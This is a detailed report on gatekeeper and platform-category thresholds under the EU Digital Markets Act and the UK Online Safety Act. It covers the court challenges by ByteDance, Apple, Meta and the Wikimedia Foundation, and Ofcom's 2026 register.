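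### Court challenges and other assistants

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that OpenAI has challenged its designation. If the Commission notified the company on the day of the announcement, the two-month deadline for bringing a case, extended by ten days for distance, passed around 10 November. OpenAI may have filed a case that isn't public yet, because the EU's Official Journal usually publishes notices of new cases some weeks after they are filed.

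Without such a case, the courts may not decide how Article 3(j) applies to chatbots for some time. They may face a similar question sooner because Google has asked the General Court to annul the order requiring it to share its search data. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) notes that the order expressly covers AI services with search functions.

ChatGPT is the only AI assistant on the Commission's list of designated services. The list doesn't show which services the Commission is still assessing, so others could be under review. Before the ChatGPT decision, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said only that the Commission had to analyse language models "case-by-case", GDN Online reported.

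## Wikipedia and the UK Online Safety Act: user numbers combined with product features

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers services on which people can see what other users post, including social networks, forums and Wikipedia. All of them must deal with illegal content, and some large ones have extra duties. A service that almost everybody in the UK used could still stay out of the top tier, called Category 1, if it lacked certain features, whereas 45 million users are enough to put a platform in the EU's top tier.

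Ofcom, the communications regulator, assesses each service and keeps a public register of those that meet the tests. It cannot add or omit a service based on how dangerous it is.

### The two tests

The tests are in the Act's *Threshold Conditions Regulations 2025*, which the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, signed that February. A service is in Category 1 if it meets either of them:

- It has more than 34 million monthly UK users and uses a content recommender system.
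- It has more than 7 million monthly UK users, uses a content recommender system, and lets users forward or share other people's posts with other users of the service.

The user number is an average over the six months before Ofcom's assessment and includes only people who use the part of the service with user posts. A content recommender system is a system that, using algorithms, determines or "otherwise affects" how users may come across each other's content. This definition covers TikTok's personalised feed and, read literally, might also cover a list of posts sorted by date.

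Ofcom proposed both tests in February 2024. Its research had found that recommender systems and sharing features did most to spread posts easily, quickly and widely. It judged that a recommender system alone could do this on a service used by half the population (about 34 million people), but that a service used by a tenth of the population would probably need sharing as well. It expected 12 to 16 services to qualify.

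### Why ministers accepted them

Johnson (2025), the High Court judge in *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, describes how the technology secretary at the time objected to Ofcom's tests in March 2024. The secretary said that the tests would probably cover Amazon but not Pornhub, and that they left out small but risky services. Officials replied that Category 1 was meant for services with a significant influence on public debate. Other parts of the Act dealt with pornography and the protection of children.

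The Act also required ministers to consider how far and how fast content spreads, which is different from how harmful it is. It seems to have allowed a test based on features alone, but Ofcom advised that spread depends heavily on audience size. Kyle, who took office that July, raised the problem of suicide forums before accepting the advice in September.

Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026) say the regulator can still act against small services over illegal content and content harmful to children. Putting a suicide forum in Category 1 might achieve little, because one of the main extra duties is to let adults filter out posts that promote suicide, and people who visit such a forum to read those posts are unlikely to turn the filter on.

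Officials knew that the tests might cover Wikipedia, though they hadn't originally expected this. They considered exempting charities or services without advertising, counting only people who interact with a recommender, and covering only recommenders that are "integral" to a service. They advised against all three approaches because an exception written without further research could create loopholes. Ofcom believed it had no power to do that research until the first regulations were in force. The junior minister, Baroness Jones, agreed "reluctantly" and wrote that "our hands are largely tied by the constraints of the Act".

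### The threat to volunteer editors

The Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that hosts Wikipedia, challenged the regulations in court together with a volunteer editor identified only as BLN. About 26 million people in the UK use Wikipedia each month. Most only read articles they went looking for, but a few of the site's tools might count as recommender systems. One is the New Pages Feed, which most readers never see. It lists new articles for volunteers to check and uses algorithms to sort them and predict their quality.

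The Foundation was most worried about identity verification. A Category 1 service must offer adults a way to verify their identity and a way to filter out users who haven't. WiredGov's *Ofcom's Additional Duties for Category 1 Services* stresses that nobody has to verify their identity or use the filter.

But the filter must prevent unverified users from interacting with anything its user posts. This would block replies on a social network and could block edits on Wikipedia. PPC Land's *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 status but stays on Ofcom watch list* (2026) attributes to the Foundation the argument that a vandal could verify their identity, insert a false claim into an article and stop anonymous volunteers from correcting it. The digital-rights group EFF therefore argued that the law would effectively force the Foundation to verify many contributors. BLN gave the court extensive evidence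 of threats against Wikipedia administrators, including BLN, and feared that a hack or leak could expose editors who had given their names.

The filter must also make its users less likely to see text by unverified people. This is hard on Wikipedia because many people write each article. Eleven editors contributed to just the first sentence of the article on Queen Elizabeth II.

### Why the Foundation lost

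Johnson dismissed the case in August 2025. The Foundation's first argument was that Kyle had failed in his duty under the Act to consider how the features affect the spread of content, because he had ignored tools like the New Pages Feed that hardly spread anything. The judge held that the duty was general and didn't require Kyle to work through every way in which each feature might operate on every kind of service.

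The second argument was that the tests were irrational because they covered features that played only a minor part in a service and ignored how much time users spent there. Users spend about 18 minutes a month on Wikipedia, compared with 32 hours on the sites of Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Johnson agreed that the tests were imperfect but held that a broad rule can be rational even if it covers some of the wrong services. Nobody had offered a worked-out alternative, and it would be hard to define an "integral" recommender or measure how long people spend on the content it recommends.

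Johnson accepted part of the Foundation's criticism. Rules like this usually make sense when officials must make a huge number of decisions, but fewer than 20 services were likely to be in Category 1. Ofcom could have judged each one individually, but Parliament had chosen general criteria.

To bring its human-rights claim, the Foundation had to show that the regulations affected it. The claim failed because the Foundation told the court that Wikipedia was "likely" to be in Category 1 but had told Ofcom the opposite, and it didn't ask the judge to decide the question. Other companies could easily face the same problem, since arguing convincingly in court that a rule covers them weakens their argument to the regulator that it doesn't.

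The last claim was that the government should have treated a charity differently from large social media companies. The judge found no evidence that only profit-making companies could endanger public debate.

### What the judge left open

Johnson warned that the ruling was not a "green light" for rules that would significantly impede Wikipedia. Ofcom had to interpret the regulations compatibly with human rights as far as possible, and Johnson mentioned several readings that might exclude Wikipedia. Volunteer moderators might not count as "users" while they are moderating, so tools that only they can use would be irrelevant. The definition of a recommender system could also be limited to systems that recommend content to users generally.

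If Ofcom put Wikipedia in Category 1, the Wikimedia Foundation could challenge that decision. If the decision was lawful but Wikipedia couldn't operate under the Category 1 duties, the government might have to amend the regulations or use its power to exempt low-risk types of service.

Mr Justice Johnson also suggested a way to comply with part of the filter duty. Readers who chose to turn on the filter would see only pages whose current text came entirely from verified editors, which would exclude most of Wikipedia. He acknowledged that the problem of blocked edits would need a separate solution.

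### Fewer readers or fewer tools

The Wikimedia Foundation told the court that it might have to cap the number of UK visitors or remove features to keep Wikipedia out of Category 1. Cutting monthly users from 26 million to 7 million would mean turning away 19 million people a month, or 73% of its UK audience. Because user numbers are averaged over six months, the cap would have to be in place for the full six months before an assessment. One month at 26 million and five at 6 million would still average 9.3 million.

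A cap would shut out editors as well as readers, so fewer people could correct mistakes. Removing the New Pages Feed would also make it harder to find poor articles. Volunteers police Wikipedia fairly well. According to a study the Foundation cited, they remove rule-breaking material in a median time of 61 seconds.

The Foundation had an obvious reason to emphasize drastic consequences, though the government didn't challenge its evidence. The charity could lawfully have used either measure to avoid rules it told a judge it didn't see how it could follow. Both measures would have hurt the public, and removing the feed could have made the site less safe.

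### The cheapest way out

If N is the number of UK users in millions, R means that the service has a recommender and S that it has sharing, the two tests combine into one:

$$\text{Category 1} = R \text{ and } \big(N > 34 \ \text{ or } \ (N > 7 \text{ and } S)\big)$$

A service of any size can therefore avoid designation by removing its recommender. A service with between 7 and 34 million users can instead remove sharing, but a larger one can't avoid designation that way. As with Nvidia's first export chips, a company has to stop meeting only one of the required criteria, and it can choose whichever is easiest to give up.

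Sharing would probably be the easier feature for Wikipedia to give up. The tools that might count as sharing include a link shortener and a QR code generator, and readers could manage without them by copying a page's address. Losing these tools would do far less damage than losing the New Pages Feed. But the regulations don't define forwarding or sharing, so the Foundation couldn't be sure which tools to remove. It feared that even the process by which users choose the daily featured image might count.

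A commercial forum with 12 million UK users could also drop its share button and keep its feed. Posts would circulate less, but the feed would still determine what people see. Dropping the share button wouldn't be enough for a video app with 40 million users, which would have to give up its recommender or lose 6 million users.

An app like that depends heavily on its recommender. Without it, people would have to search for videos or follow accounts they already knew, and new creators would struggle to find an audience. Suppose recommendations account for 70% of viewing, and people replace half of that by finding videos themselves. Viewing would fall by 35%, and advertising revenue would probably fall with it. Complying with the extra duties would probably cost much less than removing the recommender.

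The definition is also broad enough that a service may still meet it after changing or limiting its recommendations. If a platform replaced its personalised feed with a list of the most popular videos, an algorithm would still affect what people see. If it let users turn recommendations off, it would still use a recommender. The definition isn't limited to what UK users see, so removing recommendations only in the UK might not be enough.

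A messaging app might give up a recommender more easily. Meta owns both WhatsApp and Messenger, but Ofcom has put WhatsApp in Category 1 and not Messenger, which has at least 25.5 million UK users. Both let people forward messages, so the difference is presumably that WhatsApp has a recommender, perhaps in its Channels feature. If so, Meta might be able to take WhatsApp out of Category 1 by no longer suggesting channels, without changing how private messages work.

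A company that removes a feature can ask Ofcom to reassess the service at any time. In the EU, a platform has to stay below the user threshold for a year before it loses its status.

### The register of July 2026

The Foundation decided not to appeal, and Ofcom published its *Register of categorised services* on 10 July 2026. The register lists eleven services in Category 1: Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Quora, Reddit, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok, WhatsApp, X and YouTube. Wikipedia is on a separate list of "emerging" Category 1 services, which have no extra duties but are close enough to the thresholds for Ofcom to watch.

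In *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 designation under the UK Online Safety Act*, Bradley-Schmieg (2026), a lawyer for the Foundation, writes that Ofcom's decision rests on "a novel reading of the law". Ofcom promised in July to publish its decisions on the registered services in the coming months, but its reasoning on Wikipedia does not appear to be public. Since Wikipedia has far more than 7 million users, Ofcom must have concluded that Wikipedia lacks a recommender, a sharing feature, or both.

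If Wikipedia has no recommender, it will stay out of Category 1 however many users it gains. If it has a recommender but no sharing feature, it will enter Category 1 once it passes 34 million users, about 31% more than it has now.

Ofcom put Wikipedia on the watch list because of its number of users. The minimum for the list is 25.5 million, or 75% of the higher threshold of 34 million, and the Wikimedia Foundation's estimate is just above it at 26 million. The Foundation told Ofcom that it estimates users by counting devices and dividing by 2.4, the average number of devices per internet user in one survey. If it estimated its UK audience this way, it counted about 62.4 million devices. Dividing by 2.5 would give about 25 million people and take Wikipedia off the list, while dividing by 1.8 would put it above the higher threshold.

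Some other services that had worried ministers are also missing from Category 1. Amazon and Google Maps are not on the register at all, and eBay and Pornhub are in Category 2B, which has fewer duties. Ofcom refused a request for correspondence about Google Maps and Amazon because the search would cost too much (Ofcom, *Freedom of Information request*, 2026). It is therefore hard to tell how broadly Ofcom reads "content recommender system".

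### Appeals by Meta, Roblox and Quora

Companies on the register had one month to appeal to the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court. According to Eastern Eye's *Why is Meta fighting Ofcom on multiple fronts*, Meta is contesting the status of Instagram and WhatsApp, and Roblox and Quora are challenging theirs. Meta says it objects to how Ofcom interprets the law, not to the law itself. In Biometric Update's *Meta appeals Ofcom’s categorization of Instagram, WhatsApp in effort to stall OSA*, former technology minister Damian Collins calls Meta's appeal a deliberate attempt to delay the Act.

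An appeal is attractive even to a company that expects to lose. It suspends the relevant extra duties until the case ends, whereas a company challenging its designation in the EU normally has to comply in the meantime. A company that loses its appeal also won't generally have to pay Ofcom's costs, according to Pinsent Masons' *Costs rules stand for Online Safety Act appeals*. So far the suspension has made only a modest difference. Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* (2026) notes that many of the most significant duties don't start until Ofcom has finished its codes of practice, which it has promised by mid-2027. The suspension would matter more if an appeal lasted beyond then.

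Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the tribunal reviews whether Ofcom acted lawfully. If it finds a mistake, it must send the decision back to Ofcom to reconsider; it can't take a service off the register itself. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have ruled on any of these appeals.

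## TikTok: trying to rebut the gatekeeper presumption

When Amazon challenged the Digital Services Act's user threshold, it argued that the EU could have used a rebuttable presumption instead, as the Digital Markets Act does. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, exceeds the Digital Markets Act's thresholds and has been trying to rebut that presumption since 2023. It has won several points of law but has so far lost every ruling.

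The Digital Markets Act is meant to keep digital markets open to competitors and fair to the businesses that rely on large platforms. It imposes duties on gatekeepers for each "core platform service" named in the Commission's designation, such as a social network, search engine or web browser. According to Courthouse News' *TikTok tells Europe's top court it isn't Big Tech royalty*, a gatekeeper may have to open parts of its platform to rivals, limit how it combines personal data across services and stop favouring its own products. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide annual turnover.

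### Three conditions and their numbers

Article 3(1) sets three qualitative conditions for being a gatekeeper, and Article 3(2) sets numerical thresholds at which the Commission presumes a company meets each one. The table compares these thresholds with ByteDance's position, as recorded in the General Court's (2024) judgment on the designation (T-1077/23).

| Condition | Presumed if | ByteDance |
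|---|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same service in at least three member states | Turnover too low, but market value above €75 billion; TikTok available in every member state |
| A core platform service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year | 125 million end users and more than 10,000 business users in 2022 |
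| An entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | Both user thresholds met in each of the last three financial years | Both met in 2020, 2021 and 2022 |

A gatekeeper has to meet all three conditions, so ByteDance could escape by defeating any one of the presumptions.

A company that reaches these figures must notify the Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to decide. Under Article 3(5), the company can argue in its notification that, "exceptionally", it doesn't meet the conditions in Article 3(1) because of the circumstances in which its service operates. If these arguments are substantiated well enough to "manifestly call into question" the presumptions, the Commission may open a market investigation. Otherwise, it may reject them and designate the company immediately.

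Companies have good reason to want an investigation. Every company whose arguments led to one had avoided designation for the service in question, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, which covers a May 2026 hearing in ByteDance's case.

ByteDance sent its notification on 3 July 2023. It claimed that TikTok was a video-sharing platform, not a social network, and that it hadn't yet met the user thresholds for three years. The claim about thresholds probably relied on counting only "registered" business accounts, which TikTok had introduced in 2022. The Commission counted every self-identified business account. On 5 September it rejected all of ByteDance's arguments and designated the company a gatekeeper, with TikTok as its gateway service.

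In court, ByteDance no longer disputed the figures or the social-network label. It argued only that it had done enough to rebut the presumptions.

### How strong a rebuttal must be

ByteDance thought that raising doubts, or giving enough evidence to make a case at first sight, should get it an investigation. The General Court disagreed in July 2024. It pointed to the law's words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" and held that a company, which bears the burden of proof, needs "a high degree of plausibility" to challenge the presumptions.

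This is still less than conclusively disproving the presumption, and the court said it would be wrong to require that much. ByteDance argued that the Commission had done so by asking for "convincing" evidence. The court rejected this argument because the Commission had used the word only once and had otherwise applied the right test.

The court was more generous about the kinds of evidence allowed. The Commission can't reject an argument just because it isn't expressed in figures, since the three conditions aren't either. The court also treated the relevant factors listed in the Act's preamble, such as how far a service exceeds the thresholds and for how many years, as examples. The only factor listed for the third condition is the number of years above the thresholds, which is what creates the presumption, so companies limited to that factor could never rebut it.

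A company can't, however, dispute how its market is defined, as it would in an ordinary competition case, or claim that its conduct makes the market more efficient. Its arguments must also relate directly to at least one of the three presumptions. ByteDance had also argued that designating TikTok would burden a challenger and so defeat the Act's purpose. The court agreed with the Commission that this argument didn't address any particular presumption and could be ignored. A company that meets the three conditions therefore can't avoid designation by arguing that regulating it would do more harm than good.

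A company must also send its arguments with the notification and say which condition each one concerns. It can present new evidence in court only to answer a point in the decision that it had no earlier chance to comment on. ByteDance's notification included some data about competitors to show that TikTok wasn't an important gateway. When ByteDance used similar data in court to show that its position wasn't entrenched, the judges refused to consider them, partly because the company had filed them under the wrong condition.

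### A market value earned in China

ByteDance met the first presumption only because of its market value. It argued that this value came mainly from its business in China and was a poor measure of its impact in Europe. TikTok's EU revenue was less than 5% of the group's worldwide revenue.

The General Court reasoned that high EU turnover shows that a company already makes money from its European users, while a high market value combined with many European users suggests that it soon could. The court held that the source of that value doesn't matter, because ByteDance can use money made in China to strengthen TikTok in Europe. ByteDance could have tried to prove that cultural or regulatory barriers prevented it from doing so, but it gave no such evidence, and TikTok's rapid growth in the EU suggested otherwise.

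The court did find that the Commission made a legal error by dismissing ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant because the company met the market-value threshold. Low turnover can't rebut the presumption by itself, since the law would then in effect require a company to meet both thresholds instead of either one. But it can support other evidence that a valuable company has only a limited presence in the EU. A company worth €80 billion might have a decent case if it had 46 million EU users, flat revenue and a legal obstacle to investing in Europe.

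The court annuls a decision for this kind of error only if the error could have affected the outcome. ByteDance's other arguments on this condition had all failed, and low turnover alone wasn't enough, so the designation stood.

### The missing ecosystem

Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta each run many connected services, which can make it hard for users to leave and for competitors to enter. ByteDance argued that it had no such "ecosystem" and that TikTok was therefore not an important gateway.

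The court replied that ByteDance had only asserted this. The law can't require a company to take unrealistic steps to rebut a presumption, but ByteDance could easily have listed its European services and explained how they were related, and nobody was better placed to do so.

TikTok's argument that it lacked an ecosystem would have failed anyway, because the Act doesn't require a gatekeeper to have one. A social network can attract users and businesses just because many others already use it. TikTok had reached about half the size of Facebook and Instagram within a few years, so any lack of an ecosystem had not held it back much.

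The Commission breached ByteDance's right to be heard. Its decision said that ByteDance had an ecosystem, including the video-editing app CapCut, but it had never told ByteDance that it thought so. To get a decision annulled for such a breach, a company need only show that the result might have been different without it. ByteDance couldn't show this, because the Commission's other reasons had assumed that it had no ecosystem. The Commission can protect a decision from some procedural errors by giving alternative reasons for it.

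### Users who are also on Instagram

ByteDance's main argument was that its users were not locked in. In its data, about 82% of TikTok users also used Instagram and 77% used Facebook, so businesses could reach the same people there. Using several competing services is usually called multi-homing.

The General Court accepted that multi-homing, where people use several competing platforms, can be relevant, but said it is normal for social networks. ByteDance's own data showed that more than 65% of users on each network also used two others. If this were enough to rebut the presumption, almost no social network could be a gatekeeper, although the Act expressly covers social networks.

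ByteDance also pointed out that the overlap was lopsided. Only 48% of Instagram users and 38% of Facebook users were on TikTok, which it took as a sign that TikTok had less hold over its users. The Commission answered that this was to be expected because the other two networks were older and larger. Simple arithmetic supports the Commission. If T and F are the numbers of TikTok and Facebook users, and B is the number of people who use both, then:

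$$\frac{B/T}{B/F} = \frac{F}{T}$$

The ratio between the two percentages is therefore the ratio between the sizes of the networks. For Facebook it is 77/38, or about 2.0, and for Instagram it is 82/48, or about 1.7. These ratios roughly match what the Commission had said about the networks' sizes, and they don't measure how attached people are to TikTok.

Data on how much people use each network would have been better evidence, but ByteDance gave the Commission none. Someone who spends two hours a day on TikTok and opens Facebook once a week uses both, but a business might reach that person much more easily on TikTok. The Commission cited reports that people, especially young people, spend more time on TikTok than on other networks, and ByteDance didn't dispute this. ByteDance argued that watching videos isn't really social networking. But it had already accepted in court that TikTok was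 a social network, and the Act's definition of one includes sharing and discovering videos.

The judges then considered whether businesses "depend" on TikTok. They held that a business does if TikTok is an important channel for reaching its users and the business needs a TikTok account to use that channel, even if there are other ways to reach those users.

Almost any social network meets the second part of this test, because a business needs an account to reach people there. The result therefore depends mostly on whether the channel is "important", and the court's main evidence for that was the number of users. This makes the presumption hard to rebut, because it is also based on the number of users. ByteDance might have done better with evidence that businesses lost few customers when they left TikTok, which would have measured dependence more directly.

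### Smaller than Facebook

ByteDance also compared TikTok's size with that of other networks. The Commission had already found that TikTok was about half the size of Facebook or Instagram and growing quickly. In court, ByteDance said for the first time that TikTok had only 5–10% of the combined users of nine platforms, including YouTube, LinkedIn and Reddit.

The court refused to consider this figure because ByteDance hadn't given it to the Commission. It also objected that some of the platforms weren't social networks. YouTube, for example, is a video-sharing service under the Act.

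Another problem with the figure is that its total counts a person once for each of the nine platforms they use. The more platforms people use, the more this understates each platform's reach. If everyone used all nine, each would have only 11% of the total despite reaching everybody.

ByteDance noted that Microsoft had used the small size of its Bing search engine and Edge browser to avoid designation. But those services were different kinds of service from TikTok and were much smaller than their main competitors, Bing by a factor of 25 and Edge by a factor of ten.

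ByteDance then argued that TikTok earned little from advertising, in total and per user, and that businesses weren't very active on it. The Commission had called the advertising figures irrelevant because the Act treats social networks and online advertising as separate services. The court found this to be another error. Businesses often use advertising to reach customers, so the figures could in principle show how important TikTok is to them.

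The error did not change the outcome, because the Commission had also rejected the figures as too weak, and the court agreed. A young network may put growth ahead of revenue. Businesses can also post their own videos or pay influencers, and ByteDance gave no data on either. Its figures on business activity covered only registered accounts, a small part of the total.

### A challenger that had grown

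To rebut the third presumption, ByteDance argued that TikTok was a challenger and that competitors had successfully attacked its position. It said that Meta and Alphabet had copied TikTok's short-video format with Reels and Shorts, which were growing quickly, and that many users and advertisers had left TikTok.

The General Court held that a position can be entrenched without being unassailable. TikTok had kept gaining more users than it lost, despite its imitators. The court also gave little weight to competition from Meta and Alphabet, because both are gatekeepers. The Act is mainly meant to help other companies compete with gatekeepers, and those companies could have little chance of entering the market even if three very large companies competed fiercely with one another.

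ByteDance also claimed, for the first time at the hearing, that smaller companies had contested its position. It submitted a chart showing when various TikTok imitators had launched, but the court excluded it as too late. Even if admitted, the chart wouldn't have helped much, since it didn't show how large the imitators had become.

The court accepted that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018, when the current version launched in the EU, but thought that it had rapidly become a gatekeeper. This shows a difficulty with a test that looks back three years, because a company that grows fast enough to threaten the incumbents may soon have the same duties as they do. The Commission regards this as the purpose of the law. Courthouse News reports that, at the later appeal hearing, the Commission's lawyers said the Act was written to catch fast-growing platforms before their position becomes untouchable.

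### No pause in the duties

ByteDance sued in November 2023 and asked the court to handle the case quickly, agreeing to drop some of its arguments if the court did so. The court ruled after eight months, much faster than usual.

ByteDance also asked the court to suspend the designation until the judgment, saying that complying before then would cause it irreparable harm (games fray, 2024). The court's president refused on 9 February 2024. Lacourt (2024), in *CJEU*, describes the decision as the first pronouncement on how the Act applies.

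The duties began a month later. A spokesperson told Kroet (2024) that TikTok had already taken measures to comply by the March deadline (*TikTok must comply with EU Digital Markets Act*). Even if the General Court had ruled for ByteDance that July, the company would have borne the initial cost of compliance.

### The argument over "calling into question"

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice on 26 September 2024, according to Agence Europe's *TikTok goes to Court of Justice of EU*. Since the appeal was limited to questions of law, ByteDance's strongest argument was about the standard of proof.

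A panel of 15 judges heard the case (C-627/24 P) on 12 May 2026. ByteDance told them that it only had to "call into question" its status and not prove it wrong outright, as Crofts (2026), in *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*, reports. It read Article 3(5) as containing two tests:

- To avoid designation without an investigation, a company must demonstrate that it is an exception and does not meet the conditions in Article 3(1).
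- To get an investigation, it needs only well-supported arguments that manifestly call a presumption into question. They don't have to be conclusive, or even correct.

In ByteDance's view, the General Court had merged the test for opening an investigation with the test for rebutting the presumption by applying the word "exceptionally" to both. ByteDance said this meant a company had to nearly win its case before the Commission would investigate its arguments.

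The Commission said that there was one test, that the company bore the burden of proof throughout, and that the General Court had described the standard correctly. The judges asked whether ByteDance's two tests would lead to different results. Wolters Kluwer also doubts that they would, because "manifestly" is already demanding. Read literally, it could require evidence so clear that it needs no further proof.

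That reading would leave an investigation with little to do, which is a good reason to take the word less literally. ByteDance's approach also has a practical advantage. A company must prepare its evidence before it knows what the Commission will say, so it makes sense to ask for less at that stage and more later. The Commission gave ByteDance its preliminary views on 26 July 2023, and ByteDance replied a week later.

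On the other hand, the EU introduced the presumptions to avoid long investigations. Almost any company with good lawyers can raise a doubt about whether it is an "important gateway". If doubts were enough, the Commission might have to investigate nearly every company that objected. The Commission also uses the word "manifestly" when it assesses challenges under the AI Act, so how the word is interpreted may affect developers of AI models.

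ByteDance also repeated its argument about multi-homing. CNA's *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court* reports that the company's lawyer said 70–80% of TikTok users also use several other platforms. The Commission replied that particular groups of users may still depend on TikTok.

Finally, ByteDance complained that the Commission had sent its preliminary views and then added new facts to its final decision, some of them from online articles and blogs. The Commission answered that it had written those views very soon after the notification, so they couldn't have contained its full assessment.

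### Advocate General Biondi's opinion

On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Andrea Biondi advised the Court of Justice to dismiss the appeal. An advocate general's opinion is independent and doesn't bind the judges. They follow such opinions in about four out of five cases, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*.

Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, analyses Biondi's reasoning. Biondi called the General Court's use of "exceptionally" "unfortunate" but kept its standard of a high degree of plausibility. Biondi said the arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses".

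Suppose a company shows that 95% of the businesses on its platform made no sales there in the past year. Under Biondi's version, the Commission would probably have to take this evidence seriously unless it could quickly point to a flaw, such as a survey that covered only a few of the businesses. ByteDance's figures on registered accounts had such a flaw.

Biondi sided with ByteDance on one point. Article 3(5) says the Commission "may" open an investigation when a company's arguments are good enough, and the Commission had told the judges this left it some discretion. Biondi thought the Commission can't reject such arguments without investigating. If the court agrees, a company that meets the standard will have a right to an investigation unless the Commission accepts its arguments. This doesn't help ByteDance, because Biondi also thought the General Court made no legal error in rejecting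 its arguments.

Schrepel notes that this system reverses ordinary EU competition law on dominant companies, where the authority has to prove its case and a company can bring new evidence to court. Biondi would require all rebuttal evidence to come with the notification. EU lawmakers chose the reversal because competition cases had taken too long. But it leaves companies with almost no earlier rulings to help them judge how much evidence is enough. Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the ByteDance judgment.

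The Court of Justice asked Biondi to address only part of the appeal, so the opinion does not cover some of ByteDance's arguments. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

### What the attempt cost and gained

ByteDance's rebuttal did not delay its duties, because the Commission rejected its arguments in the designation decision itself. The duties have now applied for almost 33 months. ByteDance would have gained a delay only if it had persuaded the Commission to investigate before designating it. In the UK, Meta and Roblox suspended their extra duties just by appealing.

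ByteDance also had to pay the Commission's legal costs for the General Court case, including those for its failed request for a suspension. These legal costs were probably small compared with the cost of complying, which is not public.

ByteDance does not seem to have revealed many secrets. The published judgment replaces most of its financial figures with wide ranges or the word "confidential". A more serious rebuttal would have required it to show the Commission much more, including how its services fit together, how long people spend on each network and what businesses gain from TikTok without advertising. If young people spend more time on TikTok than elsewhere, detailed usage data would have strengthened the Commission's case, so ByteDance may have had good reason to leave them out.

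In February 2026 the General Court refused to give one of ByteDance's lawyers access to Commission documents about the company's gatekeeper designation, because the documents were related to court proceedings (Comte, 2026, *ByteDance's lawyer sees request for DMA documents rejected by EU judges*).

Other companies may benefit most, because they now know that the Commission must consider low EU turnover, advertising figures and non-numerical evidence, and that they should submit everything at the start. This could help a company only slightly above the thresholds argue for an exception. ByteDance was a poor candidate for one because it had nearly three times the required number of end users.

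Even if the Court of Justice rules for ByteDance, TikTok may not stay outside the gatekeeper rules for long. A lower standard of proof would entitle ByteDance to a proper examination of its arguments, but the Commission could still investigate and designate it again.

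## Apple, Meta and Microsoft: deciding what counts as one service

ByteDance and the Commission agreed in court that TikTok was one social network, so they argued only about what its size meant. The Digital Markets Act's thresholds, 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, apply to each core platform service separately. Apple and Meta run many connected products, so the Commission had to decide which users to add together before it could apply the thresholds.

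Suppose a company offers two browsers with 30 million users each. Neither reaches 45 million. If the Commission treats them as one browser, the number of users is:

$$N = N_1 + N_2 - N_{12}$$

Here N₁₂ is the number of people who use both. If 10 million people do, the combined browser has 50 million users and is above the threshold, but if 20 million do, it has 40 million and is still below it.

### The rules on where a service ends

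An annex to the Act explains how to separate services, and the European Commission's *Cases DMA.100013 Apple* (2023), its decision designating Apple, summarizes the rules:

- Products in different categories are always separate services, even if the company offers them together. The Act has ten categories, including social networks, messaging services, browsers and operating systems.
- Products in the same category are separate only if end users or business users use them for different purposes.
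- A company can't separate products mainly by web address or geography, so an online marketplace can't count its German and French sites separately.

Apple usually wanted its products split up, while Meta wanted two of its products joined together.

| Product | Company's position | Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Safari | Three browsers | One |
| App Store | Five stores | One |
| Apple's operating systems | Five systems | Five |
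| Facebook and Messenger | One service | Two |

### Three Safaris and five App Stores

In July 2023 Apple told the Commission that Safari was three browsers, one each for iPhones, iPads and Macs. It argued that people browse different things on each device, in different situations and for different lengths of time. Some features also differ. For example, only the iPad and Mac versions have a sidebar for tabs and bookmarks.

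Apple accepted that Safari on iPhones exceeded the thresholds by itself, so this argument could at most have limited the duties to the iPhone version.

The Commission replied that people use Safari for the same purpose on every device: to reach and interact with web content. Safari opens the same websites everywhere and synchronizes passwords, bookmarks and history between devices. Developers can write one website for all three versions. Apple's website advertised the browser as "Same Safari. Different device."

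Apple similarly argued that the App Store was five separate stores, for iPhones, iPads, Macs, Apple Watches and Apple TVs. The stores differ in how often people visit them, how many apps they offer and what kinds of apps people download. The Commission thought these were mostly differences between the devices. All five stores connect developers with people who want apps, under largely the same rules and developer agreements. Developers can also let customers buy an app once and use it on all five devices.

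The result depends a lot on how broadly one describes a purpose. App stores on a phone and a television share a purpose if it is "getting apps", but not if it is "getting games to play on the sofa". The Commission took its broad description from the Act's definition of an app store, which doesn't mention devices. In July 2026 the EU General Court agreed in *Apple Inc. v European Commission* (T-1080/23 and two joined cases), saying that lawmakers did not want a service's classification to depend on the company's technical choices. Apple had shown that people used the stores to different degrees, but not for different purposes.

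### Why the operating systems stayed separate

Apple persuaded the Commission that iOS, which runs iPhones, and iPadOS, which runs iPads, were separate services. The Commission had first intended to treat them as one. Apple then listed 30 functions that only one of the two systems had, such as Apple Pencil support on iPads and ordinary phone calls on iPhones. It also gave data on how people used each device.

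Much of this resembles the evidence that failed for Safari and the App Store. The General Court attributed the difference to the Act's definition of an operating system as software that controls the basic functions of a device or other software. The device is therefore part of an operating system's purpose, but not an app store's. This is a reasonable reading of the definitions, though it had an odd effect. In September 2023 the Commission applied the gatekeeper rules to the App Store on the iPad but not to the iPad's operating system.

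### Messenger, or Facebook's chat function

Meta argued that Messenger was just the chat function of Facebook, so the Commission should list the two as one service. A single listing would probably have exempted Messenger from the Act's duties for messaging services, which include opening them to rival messaging apps.

The EU General Court rejected the argument in June 2026 in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (T-1078/23), relying on how Meta had built and sold Messenger. On phones, most people opened Messenger through a separate app, and users could keep using it after deactivating their Facebook accounts. Meta also offered businesses special tools for Messenger and listed it separately from Facebook in its financial reports.

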